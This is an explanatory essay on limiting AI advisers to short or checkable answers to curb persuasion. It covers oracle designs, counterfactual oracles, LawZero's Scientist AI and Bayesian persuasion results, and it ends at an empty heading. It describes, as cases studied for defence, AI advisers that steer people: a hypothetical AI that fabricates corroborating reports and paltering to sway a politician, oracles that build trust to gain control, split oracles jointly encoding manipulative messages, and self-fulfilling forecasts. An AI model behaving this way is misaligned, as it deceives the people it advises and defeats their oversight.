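# Limiting AI advisers to short or checkable answers as a safeguard against persuasion

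## Why one might limit what an AI adviser can say

An AI adviser is an AI system that people consult before making a judgement or decision. General-purpose chatbots act as advisers when someone asks them what to do about a job offer or how to vote. They are unrestricted advisers, meaning they can talk at any length, argue for a position, answer objections and recommend a choice. The designers of a restricted adviser limit the length, kind or checkability of what it can say, so that it has less power to persuade. They might let it answer only yes or no, for instance, or supply only calculations and citations. Persuasion here means any communication that changes someone's belief or choice, by good means or bad. Some philosophers use the word only for influence through reasons, but a safeguard has to deal with the broader kind, since flattery and sound argument can lead a person to the same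 conclusion.

The idea grew out of research on "oracles", AI systems that can only answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, worried that a very capable oracle could still persuade its operators to give it more control. One of their two designs therefore confines the oracle to a list of answers that the operators already consider safe, which could be as short as "yes" and "no". *Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions*, a more recent list of defences against AI systems with superhuman powers of persuasion, includes restricting outputs to mathematical proofs, code and scientific text, and limiting how long people spend talking with the AI.

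Armstrong and O'Rourke were concerned with an AI escaping. An adviser on moral questions could do harm without trying to escape, by changing what people believe to be right, and people do ask chatbots moral questions. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 68,000 prompts from public records of chatbot use and 140,000 donated by 52 volunteers. It looked for prompts that ask the chatbot to make a judgement on a subjective personal matter, rather than to provide information or competing considerations. Such prompts became more common between 2023 and 2026, and the volunteers tended to underestimate how many they had written. Most concerned private dilemmas, which differ from public decisions about whose lives to save, but they suggest that many users already ask chatbots for the judgement itself.

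### Moral questions lack an answer key

Someone who follows bad directions ends up on the wrong street and learns how reliable their source is, but moral advice rarely gets tested this way. A post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) describes "sustained and credible disagreement for millennia" on every significant philosophical subject, including the dispute between consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, and deontologists, who hold that some duties bind whatever the outcome. A person who meets a brilliant argument for one side has no agreed way to check whether it is correct.

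People may not learn to distrust an AI adviser that is always wrong unless they find out the correct answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave participants 30 hard two-option puzzles in physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. A separate group had answered only 47% of them correctly. Each participant then discussed five of the puzzles with an AI adviser for up to five minutes each. Depending on the group, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation learned quickly, and came to trust the always-right adviser 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Those who got no such feedback did not learn, and the always-wrong adviser continued to persuade them 48% of the time, against 38% for the always-right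 one.

People who consult an adviser about a moral question never get the feedback, so they are always in the position of that second group. The comparison is imperfect, because people may defend a moral conviction more stubbornly than a guess about a canoe, and may change their stated opinion without changing their conduct. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants liked the AI's advice better than a human's, yet neither kind changed what they did once their own rewards depended on it. The size of the danger is uncertain, but its direction is less so, because AI systems are already very good at arguing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that these systems shift political attitudes further than champion debaters do.

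*Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog for the research organisation Forethought, accepts that philosophical answers are "generally unverifiable" but says people know many of them anyway. The blogger gives roughly 60% odds that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions, partly because recognising good philosophy is easier than producing it. Few people could write at the level of the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, but many can see that his work was very good.

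If people can recognise good reasoning far above their own level, they could judge a superior adviser's reasoning much as students judge a great teacher's, and limiting the adviser would mostly throw away good advice. But recognising good reasoning is a different skill from picking the true conclusion. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that an ideal follower of Kant, the classic deontologist, might reason just as well as an ideal utilitarian, who wants to maximise total welfare. A reader who could judge reasoning perfectly would then admire both and still not know whom to believe. The case for restriction depends heavily on this point, and it weakens if skilled reasoners, human or artificial, turn out to converge on the same conclusions.

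### Two ways an adviser can lead people astray

One danger is that an AI adviser might mislead its users in pursuit of some end other than theirs, either because its training went wrong or because somebody tampered with it. Such an adviser would engage in steering, which means moving people towards the conclusion that suits its end, whether or not that conclusion has merit.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes an invented, deliberately pessimistic scenario in which an AI advises a busy politician. The AI has given excellent advice for months, and the one time the politician ignored it, over an infrastructure bill, the state paid $40 million for emergency repairs. Now it reports that a longtime human aide is secretly disloyal. When the politician asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI gives the weakest counterarguments available.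 Reports and messages from elsewhere seem to corroborate the story, but the same AI fabricated many of them. The politician has no special reason to doubt this claim more than the AI's many earlier surprising claims that proved true. The essay also suggests that an AI would probably seldom need to lie outright, since it could highlight some facts and omit others. Misleading people with statements that are each true is called paltering, and a fact-checker who checks each statement separately will not catch it.

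The other danger is an adviser that means well and is convincing but wrong. Training could produce such an adviser. Developers who want a system to reason well about ethics have no answer key to grade it against, so they are likely to ask people which of its arguments seem best. This rewards arguments that seem good to the judges, even when they are incorrect, and the system may then argue sincerely and skillfully for a mistaken principle.

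Which defences work depends on whether an adviser is lying or sincerely mistaken. A perfect lie detector would expose an adviser that wants to mislead, but it would clear one that believes its own false conclusion. Consulting several advisers could help against a saboteur if the others have no reason to join in, but systems that learned from similar data and similar judges may well share the same mistake. Limiting what an adviser can say works regardless of its motives, because it leaves less room to argue well for a false conclusion. It does not correct the conclusion, however, so a sincere adviser with a mistaken theory of ethics will still give the wrong answer when limited to one word.

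### A commission with two programmes

Suppose a public commission can fund one of two programmes. Programme A saves 1,000 lives now, and Programme B removes a 1% chance of a disaster that would kill a million people 100 years from now. The members are conscientious but disagree with one another, and they have an AI adviser.

The commission will not be able to tell from later events whether it chose well. If it funds B and the century passes without the disaster, there was a 99% chance of that even without B. If it funds A and the disaster comes, its successors will know that it was unlucky, but not whether it was wrong.

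The usual way to compare the programmes is by expected lives saved, the number of lives at stake multiplied by the probability that the programme makes the difference. For B that is 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000, ten times the figure for A. A persuasive adviser could extend this reasoning to human extinction. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 expected lives out of eight billion, so by the same reasoning the commission should also let the thousand die for that reduction. Some philosophers accept this conclusion, and others take it as proof that the reasoning is flawed. An adviser that argues better than all the members together could probably persuade them of either view.

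### From one word to open conversation

Designers who want to limit the adviser can choose from a range of permitted outputs. Older work on oracles covers both ends of this range and some of the middle. For example, *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) covers yes/no answers as a way of controlling an oracle, as well as systems that answer mathematical questions. For the commission, the range is roughly as follows.

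| Permitted output | What the commission might receive | What the members can check |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answer | "Should we fund B?" "Yes." | Nothing in the answer itself |
| Probability | "Chance of the disaster without B: 1%" | Very little from one forecast; a long record of forecasts about nearer events would help |
| Calculation | "0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000, against 1,000" | The arithmetic, though not whether these are the right things to multiply |
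| Cited fact | "This study estimates the risk at 1%", with a reference | Whether the study exists and supports the claim, though not what the adviser left out |
| Formal proof | "If all lives count equally whenever people live them, and the programme with more expected lives saved is better, then B is better than A" | Every step, though not whether to accept the premises |
| Open dialogue | Arguments, replies to each member's doubts, a recommendation | Individual claims, if anyone has the time |

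Bandwidth, or how much the adviser can convey, mostly increases from the top of the table to the bottom. Engineers measure it in bits. An adviser that must pick one of *N* possible answers conveys at most log₂ *N* bits, so a yes/no answer carries at most one bit, and a probability in whole percentages (101 possible values) carries at most a little under seven. A 300-word reply drawn from a 20,000-word vocabulary can carry at most about 4,300 bits. A real reply of that length carries far less, because grammar and sense rule out most combinations of words, but still vastly more than a yes/no answer or a percentage.

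Counting words or claims is often more useful for conversations, and Hackenburg and colleagues look at claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims made in a conversation. Neither measure captures framing, which is the wording, order or reference point used to present the same information. "B saves 10,000 expected lives" and "there is a 99% chance that B makes no difference" both accurately describe the same programme and are about equally long.

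### Short answers and checkable answers

An AI adviser's answer can be brief without being easy to verify, and the two properties protect against different things.

The yes/no answer at the top of the table is a verdict, a recommendation or judgement given without reasons. Its brevity leaves the adviser no room for rhetoric, but it also leaves the members no reasoning to examine. If they follow it, they do so by deference, accepting the conclusion because the adviser gave it. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a similar problem with an oracle that names the research project most likely to succeed. The answer is short, but once the funder has backed that project there is nothing to compare it with. Their remedy is to fund a second project, chosen at random, and to reward the oracle according to how much better its own choice turns out. The commission cannot use this remedy because it has money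 for one programme and would have to wait a century for the result of a second.

A formal proof, by contrast, is a checkable output, meaning that the user, or a simple trusted tool, can test whether it is correct without trusting the adviser. The tool here is a small computer program that confirms that each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and it works as well on a proof of a hundred thousand lines as on one of ten. So a rule that allows only valid proofs sets no limit on length. The adviser could give the commission a proof that no member will ever read through, and the members could still be confident that its conclusion follows from its premises.

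The commission's members could not be confident that the conclusion is true. *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing proofs?* points out that when plausible premises lead to a controversial conclusion, a reader must either accept the conclusion or reject a premise, and the proof doesn't settle which to do. A member who dislikes the result can deny that a death in 100 years counts as much as a death today, or deny that expected numbers settle the matter. The adviser has also chosen which premises to start from.

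A limit on length caps the adviser's influence whether what it says is true or false, while a requirement that answers be checkable screens out some falsehoods but lets through any amount of valid material. A calculation meets both requirements fairly well, because it is short and anyone can redo it by hand.

### What the commission would receive

An unrestricted adviser would talk to the members, perhaps separately and for as long as they liked. It would explain the expected numbers, ask what troubled them, and respond. A member who thinks the far future too speculative might hear about engineers who design dams for rare floods. Another, who feels that the thousand people alive today have a special claim, might hear that future people will be just as real when the disaster comes. The adviser would then recommend B, or possibly A, and most members might well agree. Some would understand the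 question better than before and have good reasons for their view. Others would have lost an argument to a stronger opponent, and members may find it hard to tell which had happened to them.

A restricted adviser would tell the commission much less. Under the tightest rule, the commission gets only the letter "B" and has to decide how far to defer to it. Under a rule that allows calculations, citations and proofs, it gets perhaps a page, with a comparison of 10,000 expected lives to 1,000, a reference for the 1% estimate, and the two premises from which B's superiority follows. A clerk can redo the sum and look up the reference by the afternoon. But the members would have to argue out among themselves whether a probable death in a hundred years weighs as much as a certain one this year, without help from what may be the best moral reasoner available to them.

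## Fixing the list of permitted answers in advance

The strictest rule for the commission's adviser, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer, is an example of Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a list of permitted answers, L. They pessimistically assume that the oracle is arbitrarily capable and that at least one of the messages it could write would get its readers to do what suits the oracle. The designers can keep that message off the list without knowing what it is, either by approving each entry themselves or by estimating the length of the shortest harmful message and allowing only shorter ones. The second method involves much guesswork, since nobody knows how few words it takes to mislead a given reader, and a single word can sway someone who defers to the oracle.

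### A question is a list plus a reward

A list doesn't yet make a question. "A or B?" could mean which programme saves more lives, which costs less or which the members will be happier with. The rest of the question lies in the reward that the oracle receives once events have played out. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, L is a list of companies and the reward for naming company o is

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

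where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the company's rank by share performance over the following week. With 11 companies on the list, naming the best performer earns 1, the third best 0.8 and the worst 0. If the operators reverse the ranking, the same list becomes a question about which company will do worst.

The commission can write its list in a few seconds, but deciding what to reward is much harder. If the members reward the adviser when they still approve of its choice a month later, they are asking which programme they will be glad to have chosen, and the correct answer may be the one that is easier to defend in public. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that a capable oracle could infer what its operators want, so the reward can rest on goals that people recognise only when they see them. This suits moral questions, where nobody can write the standard down, but it makes approval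 the standard, and a persuasive adviser is good at winning approval.

The operators must also settle the reward for each answer before they ask the next question, and nothing later can count towards it. Otherwise, an oracle could give answers that help it collect more reward later, for example by giving sound advice on small matters to build trust before a large one. In a comment on *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's online summary of the work, a reader asked whether this assumes that the AI will cooperate. Armstrong replied that the designers supply the reward, so they can define it, and train the oracle on it, one question at a time. It is less certain that training would reliably produce such a short-sighted system. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, think it is a plausible default but know of no way to make it more likely.

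### Safe answers can add up to an unsafe message

Suppose the operators trust no message longer than 5 bits, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each oracle picks from a list L of 32 answers that the operators consider safe, but together the oracles can produce any of 32 × 32 = 1,024 messages, which nobody has vetted. As Armstrong and O'Rourke put it, the safety of every entry in L does not carry over to L × L, the set of all pairs of entries.

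The risk in splitting an answer between two oracles depends on when the operators can check each half. If they can tell whether the first half is right before they ask for the second, they can reward the first oracle and shut it down, and neither oracle gains by giving anything but its correct half. If they can judge only the complete answer, both rewards depend on the combined answer, and each oracle can supply half of a message that manipulates the reader.

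Suppose a commission has ten small projects to fund or refuse, and asks its AI adviser for a yes or no on each. No single "yes" could do much harm, but the ten answers together select one of 1,024 funding plans, and that plan might move most of the money to one region without any one answer looking odd. The members can't verify each answer before asking for the next, because no event settles whether a project deserved its money. Limiting the length of each answer therefore protects them only if they also limit how many answers they combine.

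### Answers that make themselves true

Even a vetted list leaves room for an answer that changes the thing it describes. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if announcing the answer does not change which answer is best. To define this they add a blank answer, ∅, to the list and require that

argmax E[R(o′) | o = ∅] = argmax E[R(o′)],

with both sides taken over every answer o′ in L. The left side is the answer that would have fitted events best had the oracle left the page blank. The right side is the answer that earns the most when the oracle gives it and people hear it.

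Suppose company X's shares would rise 10% this week and company Y's 8% without a forecast, and that a forecast adds 1 percentage point to whichever company the oracle names. Naming Y raises its gain only to 9%, so X is the best answer whichever company the oracle names, and the question passes. If a forecast adds 3 points, naming Y raises its gain to 11%, above X's 10%, so the oracle earns full marks for naming either company.

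According to Armstrong and O'Rourke, the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely possibility likely just by naming it, because it then determines the outcome instead of describing it. Rubi and Johannes describe a highly trusted oracle that forecasts the whole stock market. If it predicts a rise, people buy and prices rise, and if it predicts a fall, they sell and prices fall. Either forecast would be accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one, and whatever decides the choice also moves the market. An oracle trained for accuracy might favour answers that make the world easier to predict. Its designers could tell it to choose the better outcome for people, but then they would have to define "better", which they had hoped to avoid by building an oracle.

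Moral advice may be especially prone to this when people do the scoring. If the commission funds B on its adviser's word and grades the advice a year later, its members will have spent that year defending B to the public. They might have been just as satisfied with A if the adviser had recommended it. The list does limit the damage, since the commission can only choose between two programmes, but the adviser could steer it to either one and still be rewarded.

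### Rewarding the oracle only when nobody reads the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, removes the gain from influencing readers and puts no limit on length. The operators ask about some measurable quantity F, such as a company's profit next quarter, and the oracle writes down an answer o. A random process then decides, with a small probability, to hide the answer from everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure, E. After an erasure, an automatic system waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle for its accuracy. In all other cases the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer. The reward is

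R = I_E · S(F, o),

where I_E equals 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, and S is a score for accuracy. An answer that works on its readers earns nothing, because in every case where there are readers the reward is zero. The oracle does best by writing what would be most accurate if nobody ever saw it.

The score has to be a proper scoring rule, meaning one whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports its true expectation of F. A common choice is minus the squared error, −(F − o)². Suppose an adviser's evidence puts the chance of a flood at 30%, with F equal to 1 if the flood comes and 0 if it doesn't. Reporting 0.3 gives an expected penalty of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Reporting 0.5 gives 0.25, and reporting 0.9 gives 0.57. Plain distance, |F − o|, is not proper. It gives an expected penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.3 but only 0.30 for reporting 0, so the adviser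 would score best by reporting no risk of flooding.

Armstrong and O'Rourke construct a proper scoring rule from any strictly convex, differentiable function g, using S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o), where o is the forecast and F is the actual value. If the forecaster's true expectation of F is μ, its expected score is the height at μ of the tangent to g at o. Because g is strictly convex, this tangent lies below the curve everywhere except at o, so the expected score is highest when o = μ.

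They tested the design in a small simulation with 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the forecast, company number i made a profit of 26 − i. When people did see it, the profit was 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 with the forecast hidden earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. They trained a simple neural network only on the hidden forecasts. Its error on those fell to zero, but its error on the public forecasts did not, because it predicted the profit each company would have made if nobody had seen the forecast.

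The network performed as designed, but its readers don't get an accurate forecast of what the company will earn. The "6" they read is what the company would have earned had they not read the forecast, and the company then earns 7.8. A forecaster that allowed for its own influence could have announced 10.5, which would have come true, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. But that forecast would also have moved earnings much further from what they would have been had nobody read it.

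Users could also undo the protection by asking again when an erasure hides the answer, because the first answer would then be about a world in which people read the second one. Rubi and Johannes expect operators to do this in practice, perhaps by rephrasing the question. A reader of *Oracle paper* suggested that each oracle should assume that all its future answers will go unread too. Armstrong objected that the oracle would then be describing a very strange world, in which the user grows frustrated by one erasure after another, and preferred to make erasures rarer. Separate oracles cause a similar problem. Rubi and Johannes imagine two companies whose counterfactual oracles both forecast semiconductor prices. Each oracle ignores its own influence but allows for the other's, and the pair can settle only on self-fulfilling forecasts. An adviser that millions of people consult, alongside its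 competitors, would be in much the same position.

Answers can also still be persuasive under this design. In *Contest* (2019), which offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, one entrant proposed having a counterfactual oracle predict the best future posts on a research forum. Another commenter asked what would happen if another AI would have written some of those posts to manipulate readers. The oracle would pass on the manipulative text even though it would have no incentive to influence the result.

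### Moral questions that neither design can take

Both designs need a later event that can be scored. In *Contest*, Armstrong gets around this by scoring against people's own later judgement, and the commission could try something similar. The members could ask the adviser to forecast what share of them would vote for B if its answer stayed sealed. They would commit in advance to rolling a die to decide whether to open it. On one face, they would leave it sealed, debate for a month and then vote. On any other face, they would read the forecast at once.

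The members learn something about their own considered views from a forecast that 70% of them would end up favouring B, and the adviser gains nothing by skewing it. But the forecast is only as good as the debate it predicts. The members would have to hold that debate whenever the die roll required it, and the adviser would need to have learned from many earlier, similar decisions. The commission's other questions work less well.

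| Question | Fixed list of answers | Reward only if nobody reads the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will the river flood this year? | Works: people score "yes" or "no" in December, and the answer doesn't affect the rain | Works |
| How would we vote after a month's debate without the adviser? | Poor: hearing the answer sways the debate | Works, if the members sometimes hold the debate |
| Will Programme B prevent a disaster within 100 years? | No score for a century | No score for a century |
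| Does a death in 100 years matter as much as a death today? | Easy to list, but no event can settle it | Nothing to measure |
| What have we overlooked? | Nobody can list the answers in advance | No outcome to score, unless people agree to judge it themselves |

The last two rows cover much of what people want from a moral adviser. Someone unsure whether future people count equally needs either the right answer, which no later event can confirm, or a better understanding of the question, which a list of permitted answers can't provide. *Contest* acknowledges the related drawback that neither oracle can hold a long discussion to clarify what the user's terms mean.

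### Scientist AI

The counterfactual approach does not require rewarding the oracle. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) keeps the approach but replaces the reward with a simple sequence predictor. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is working on a more ambitious predictor called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes it as a safer path than building AI agents that pursue goals, and *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) draws directly on the older work on oracles.

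A user gives the system some context and a statement, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030", and its predictor returns the probability that the statement is true. The training data consist mostly of things that people wrote, which LawZero plans to label as communication acts. A web page about the flat Earth enters the data as "the Flat Earth Society said that...", which is true. Whether the Earth is flat is then a hidden variable, whose probability the predictor has to estimate from everything else in the data. A second label marks measurements, proofs and computer outputs as facts. Users ask their questions in the factual form, so they should receive an estimate of what is true instead of an imitation of what somebody would say.

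The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would hold after starting from broad initial assumptions and updating on all the data. A training run never adjusts the system based on the effects of its own answers, even if an answer persuades people or makes itself come true. LawZero calls this property consequence invariance. Researchers may record these effects as data for a later run, like any other observation.

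LawZero handles self-fulfilling answers differently from Armstrong and O'Rourke. During training, the system has to estimate what would happen if it gave each of several possible answers. Separate code then looks for an answer that remains correct after people hear it (10.5 in the company example). Sometimes several answers pass this test, as with the stock market, and the code has to choose. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest picking the one that makes the fewest commitments about the future. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, would allow the code to pick the one with the lowest estimated risk of harm. Either rule is a value judgement about which future to bring about, though outsiders can read the rule in the code. Fornasiere and colleagues add that accurately estimating the effects of each answer is still an open problem.

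*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* is LawZero's formal safety case, which it released in mid-2026. Its main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose answers would raise the odds of some harm, which the designers have specified, by more than a set amount, even with a filter that withholds answers it estimates to be too risky. At any training step,

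chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Bengio and colleagues group randomly initialised predictors by how far they fall short of the training target. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were a thousand, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

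Bengio and colleagues expect both numbers to be small because serious harm would take many errors that all point the same way. In their example, Scientist AI screens the replies of a mental-health chatbot that gradually makes 100 healthy users ill, through 100 critical replies to each. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, a fraction of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ of predictors would make all 10,000. Steering readers on a moral question would also take consistent errors across many conversations, so the argument applies to advisers too. Its weak point is the assumption of independence, because a predictor with one mistaken view of what harms people would repeat the same error every time. Bengio and colleagues present the calculation as a heuristic, and their theorem does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

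### Objections to the safety case

The theorem follows in a few lines if training does not greatly multiply the dangerous share, so the dispute is about that assumption. Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can compute either number in practice. Testing could refute the claim by finding many dangerous predictors, but it could not prove the claim. They also specify what labelling the data must achieve, but do not provide a finished algorithm for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, with experiments still to come.

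An earlier theorem from Bengio's group bounds the probability of harm from an AI agent. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* points out that the bound holds only if the true theory of the world is among those the system considers, and that checking this is about as hard as checking that the system is safe. This criticism partly applies to the newer case, which defines danger relative to the Bayesian posterior. Bengio and colleagues accept that the posterior itself may fail to recognise a hazard, so a predictor could match its target exactly and still mislead its readers.

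On moral questions this gap is wide. Labelling a record as "this philosopher wrote that torture is wrong" avoids taking sides, because the record is true whatever one thinks about ethics. But the data contain no measurements of wrongness to compare with what people have written. Bengio told 80,000 Hours in an interview that for most questions about people and society the system will have only communication acts to learn from, and must look for the best explanation of why people say what they do. The commission could ask for the probability that B is the right choice and receive 0.62, but have no way to check whether the number means anything. Bengio and colleagues state that there is "no guarantee of convergence to the moral truth". Scientist AI is meant to deal with an adviser that has hidden aims, and does much less about honest mistakes.

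Other critics doubt that a predictor is so different from an agent. In an online discussion with the same title as the 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one commenter said that a program that rates chess moves becomes a player once somebody uses its ratings to choose moves. Another replied that agency comes in degrees, and that a system is less likely to be a dangerous agent if its training does not depend on outcomes in the world. That reply seems right about the predictor, but people will use the predictor as part of a larger system. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* describes someone asking how to cure cancer and receiving a plan that includes building an AI agent to do it. A system that returned only probabilities could not write that plan, but LawZero's design also includes a component that generates hypotheses and explanations, and the system becomes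 less restricted as users see more of them.

Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge a version of the 1,024-answer problem. Their filter checks each answer before release, but they accept that many answers, each acceptable alone, could together have a larger effect. They assume that the combined effect stays within a safe limit, and say that anyone deploying the system must check this assumption for their own case.

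An honest predictor can also become part of a persuasive adviser. In the interview, Bengio explained that one can build an agent by asking the predictor how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal, which LawZero plans to do with safeguards. Without those safeguards, someone could write a thousand short messages in favour of B, ask for the probability that a particular commission member would vote for B after reading each one, and send the message with the highest probability. The member would then receive the most persuasive of the thousand messages, even if every probability was honest and well calibrated.

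## How much steering fits into a short answer

Limiting an adviser to "yes" or "no" removes nearly all of its bandwidth but may leave much of the danger. Bandwidth measures how many outcomes the adviser can choose among, not how much those outcomes matter. The commission has only to choose between Programmes A and B, so one bit is enough to settle its decision.

Ten yes/no answers can select one of 1,024 funding plans, and twenty can select one of 1,048,576. If each of those twenty answers decides a $1 million grant, the adviser can influence $20 million. If a single answer decides a $20 million budget, the adviser can influence the same sum with one-twentieth as many bits.

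The number of bits in an answer also doesn't measure how often the adviser gets the outcome it wants, which depends on whether the members follow its advice. Economists have worked this out for readers who reason perfectly.

### Steering a commission that reasons perfectly

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, asked whether someone who controls what a rational person learns can change her decision, even if she knows that is the aim. Their example is a prosecutor trying to get a judge to convict, but the same numbers can be applied to the commission. Suppose the only open question is whether B's method of preventing the disaster works. The members think there is a 30% chance that it does. They will fund B if their estimate reaches 50%, and A otherwise. The adviser knows whether the method works and wants B funded either way.

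The adviser follows a fixed rule, which the members know. When B works, it says "yes". When B doesn't work, it says "yes" 3 times in 7, at random, and "no" the rest of the time. Out of 100 commissions in this position, B works for 30, and all of them hear "yes". B fails for the other 70, and 30 of those also hear "yes". So 60 commissions hear "yes", and B works for exactly half of them. Their members now put the chance at 50% and fund B. (If they would hesitate at exactly 50%, the adviser can say "yes" slightly less often when B fails, which lifts the figure just above the line.)

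| Adviser's rule | How often B gets funded | How often the members choose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 0% | 70% |
| Always truthful | 30% | 100% |
| "Yes" if B works, and 3 times in 7 if it doesn't; the members know the rule | 60% | 70% |
| Always "yes"; the members know the rule | 0% | 70% |
| Always "yes"; the members trust it blindly | 100% | 30% |

The adviser can't raise the members' confidence on average. They end at 50% in 60 cases out of 100 and at zero in the other 40, which averages to the 30% they started with (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). Kamenica and Gentzkow call this property Bayes plausibility, and show that it is the only constraint on the adviser when the members update rationally. The decision is easier to move than the belief, because it changes at a single level of confidence. The adviser brings as many cases as possible exactly to that level and lets confidence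 fall to zero in the rest.

With this well-informed adviser, the members are right 70% of the time, the same as if they had no adviser and funded A every time. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, extend this to many yes/no questions and an AI that wants as many "yes" decisions as possible. If the questions are independent, the reader does no better than she would by guessing from what she already believes. If they are related, the AI's best rule may give her some useful information, but it closes at most half the gap between her unaided score and a perfect one. For example, members who would get 14 out of 20 questions right alone could get at most 17 right with the AI's help.

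These results assume that the adviser sticks to its rule. An adviser that could break the rule unnoticed would always say "yes", and members who expected that would ignore it. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a developer makes this kind of commitment by fixing a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and deploying it. But members would still not know what the rule is. To learn how often the adviser says "yes" to programmes that fail, they would need a record of its answers on programmes whose results they know.

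Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that an adviser that can commit does at least as well as it would in any other form of communication. So 60% is the most any adviser could achieve, on average, with members who reason perfectly, start at 30% and correctly understand how it chooses its answers. People seem to behave roughly as the theory predicts. Wu and Ye's *Competition in Persuasion* found strong support for it in a laboratory test, where senders chose noisy signals and receivers followed their suggestions.

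### When a limit on the number of answers makes a difference

The 60% ceiling applies whether the adviser gives a one-word answer or a long one. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a persuader can achieve as much by naming the action it recommends as by sending a complicated message. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (Aybas and Turkel, 2019) studies persuaders limited to a fixed number of messages, such as a loan officer who must give each borrower one of the bank's standard grades. The limit doesn't reduce what the persuader can achieve once there are as many messages as possible actions or possible states of the world, whichever is fewer. The commission has two possible actions, so two messages are enough.

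The case for short answers therefore rests on how real people differ from this ideal reader, whom no conversation can charm or wear down.

A tighter limit does restrain the adviser when there are more options than possible answers. Suppose the commission is considering four programmes, at most one of which works, and will fund a programme only if its chance of working is at least 50%. The members put the chances at 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, with a 50% chance that none works. The adviser wants them to fund a programme whether or not it works. Aybas and Turkel's solution for such games implies that the adviser succeeds 40% of the time with two possible answers, 70% with three and 100% with four. An honest adviser would need five answers, one for each programme and one for "none of them", so a limit of four would restrict it without making the steering adviser any less successful.

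Aybas and Turkel also show that going from k messages to k + 1 increases the persuader's payoff by at most 2/(k − 1) times its previous value. A third message could at most triple the payoff, and a twelfth could raise it by at most a fifth. To reduce steering, a designer has to set the limit very low, where it also does the most damage to honest advice.

### Steering can need fewer bits than the truth

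*Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (Le Treust and Tomala, 2017) considers a persuader who has many cases to argue and too few messages to cover them. A firm wants investors to approve as many of its projects as possible. Half the projects are good. An approved project earns the investors 1 if it is good and loses them 7 if it is bad, so they approve only when the chance that it is good is at least 7/8. With one yes/no message per project, the firm can get 4/7 (57.1%) of its projects approved.

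Now the investors allow only half as many messages as there are projects. If the firm spends them all on half of its projects, it gets 28.6% approved. It does better by pairing the projects and sending one message per pair. It sends the good message whenever both projects are good, never when both are bad, and one time in six when only one is good. Investors who hear the good message then believe that each project in the pair has a 7/8 chance of being good, and approve both. This happens for a third of the pairs. As the firm ties more and more projects together, the approval rate approaches 51.9%, which is only about a tenth lower than with twice as many messages.

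The reason is that a persuader doesn't need to convey everything it knows. Le Treust and Tomala measure the information in a message by how much it reduces the reader's uncertainty, using the entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit when the two possibilities are equally likely and 0 when the reader is certain. The commission starts at 30%, where H is 0.88 bits. A truthful answer removes all of this uncertainty and so conveys 0.88 bits. The rule that gets B funded 60% of the time leaves 60 commissions in 100 maximally uncertain, so an average of 0.6 bits remains and the answer conveys only 0.28.

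If a designer allows three yes/no answers for every ten such decisions, or 0.3 bits per decision, Le Treust and Tomala's theorem implies that the steering adviser could still get close to its full 60% over a large enough batch. An honest adviser would need almost nine answers for every ten decisions to report everything it knows. Designers can prevent this kind of bundling by requiring every answer to concern one named project, which would hold the firm in the example to 28.6%. The same rule would leave an honest adviser with nothing to say about half of the projects.

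### Advisers that may withhold facts but not lie

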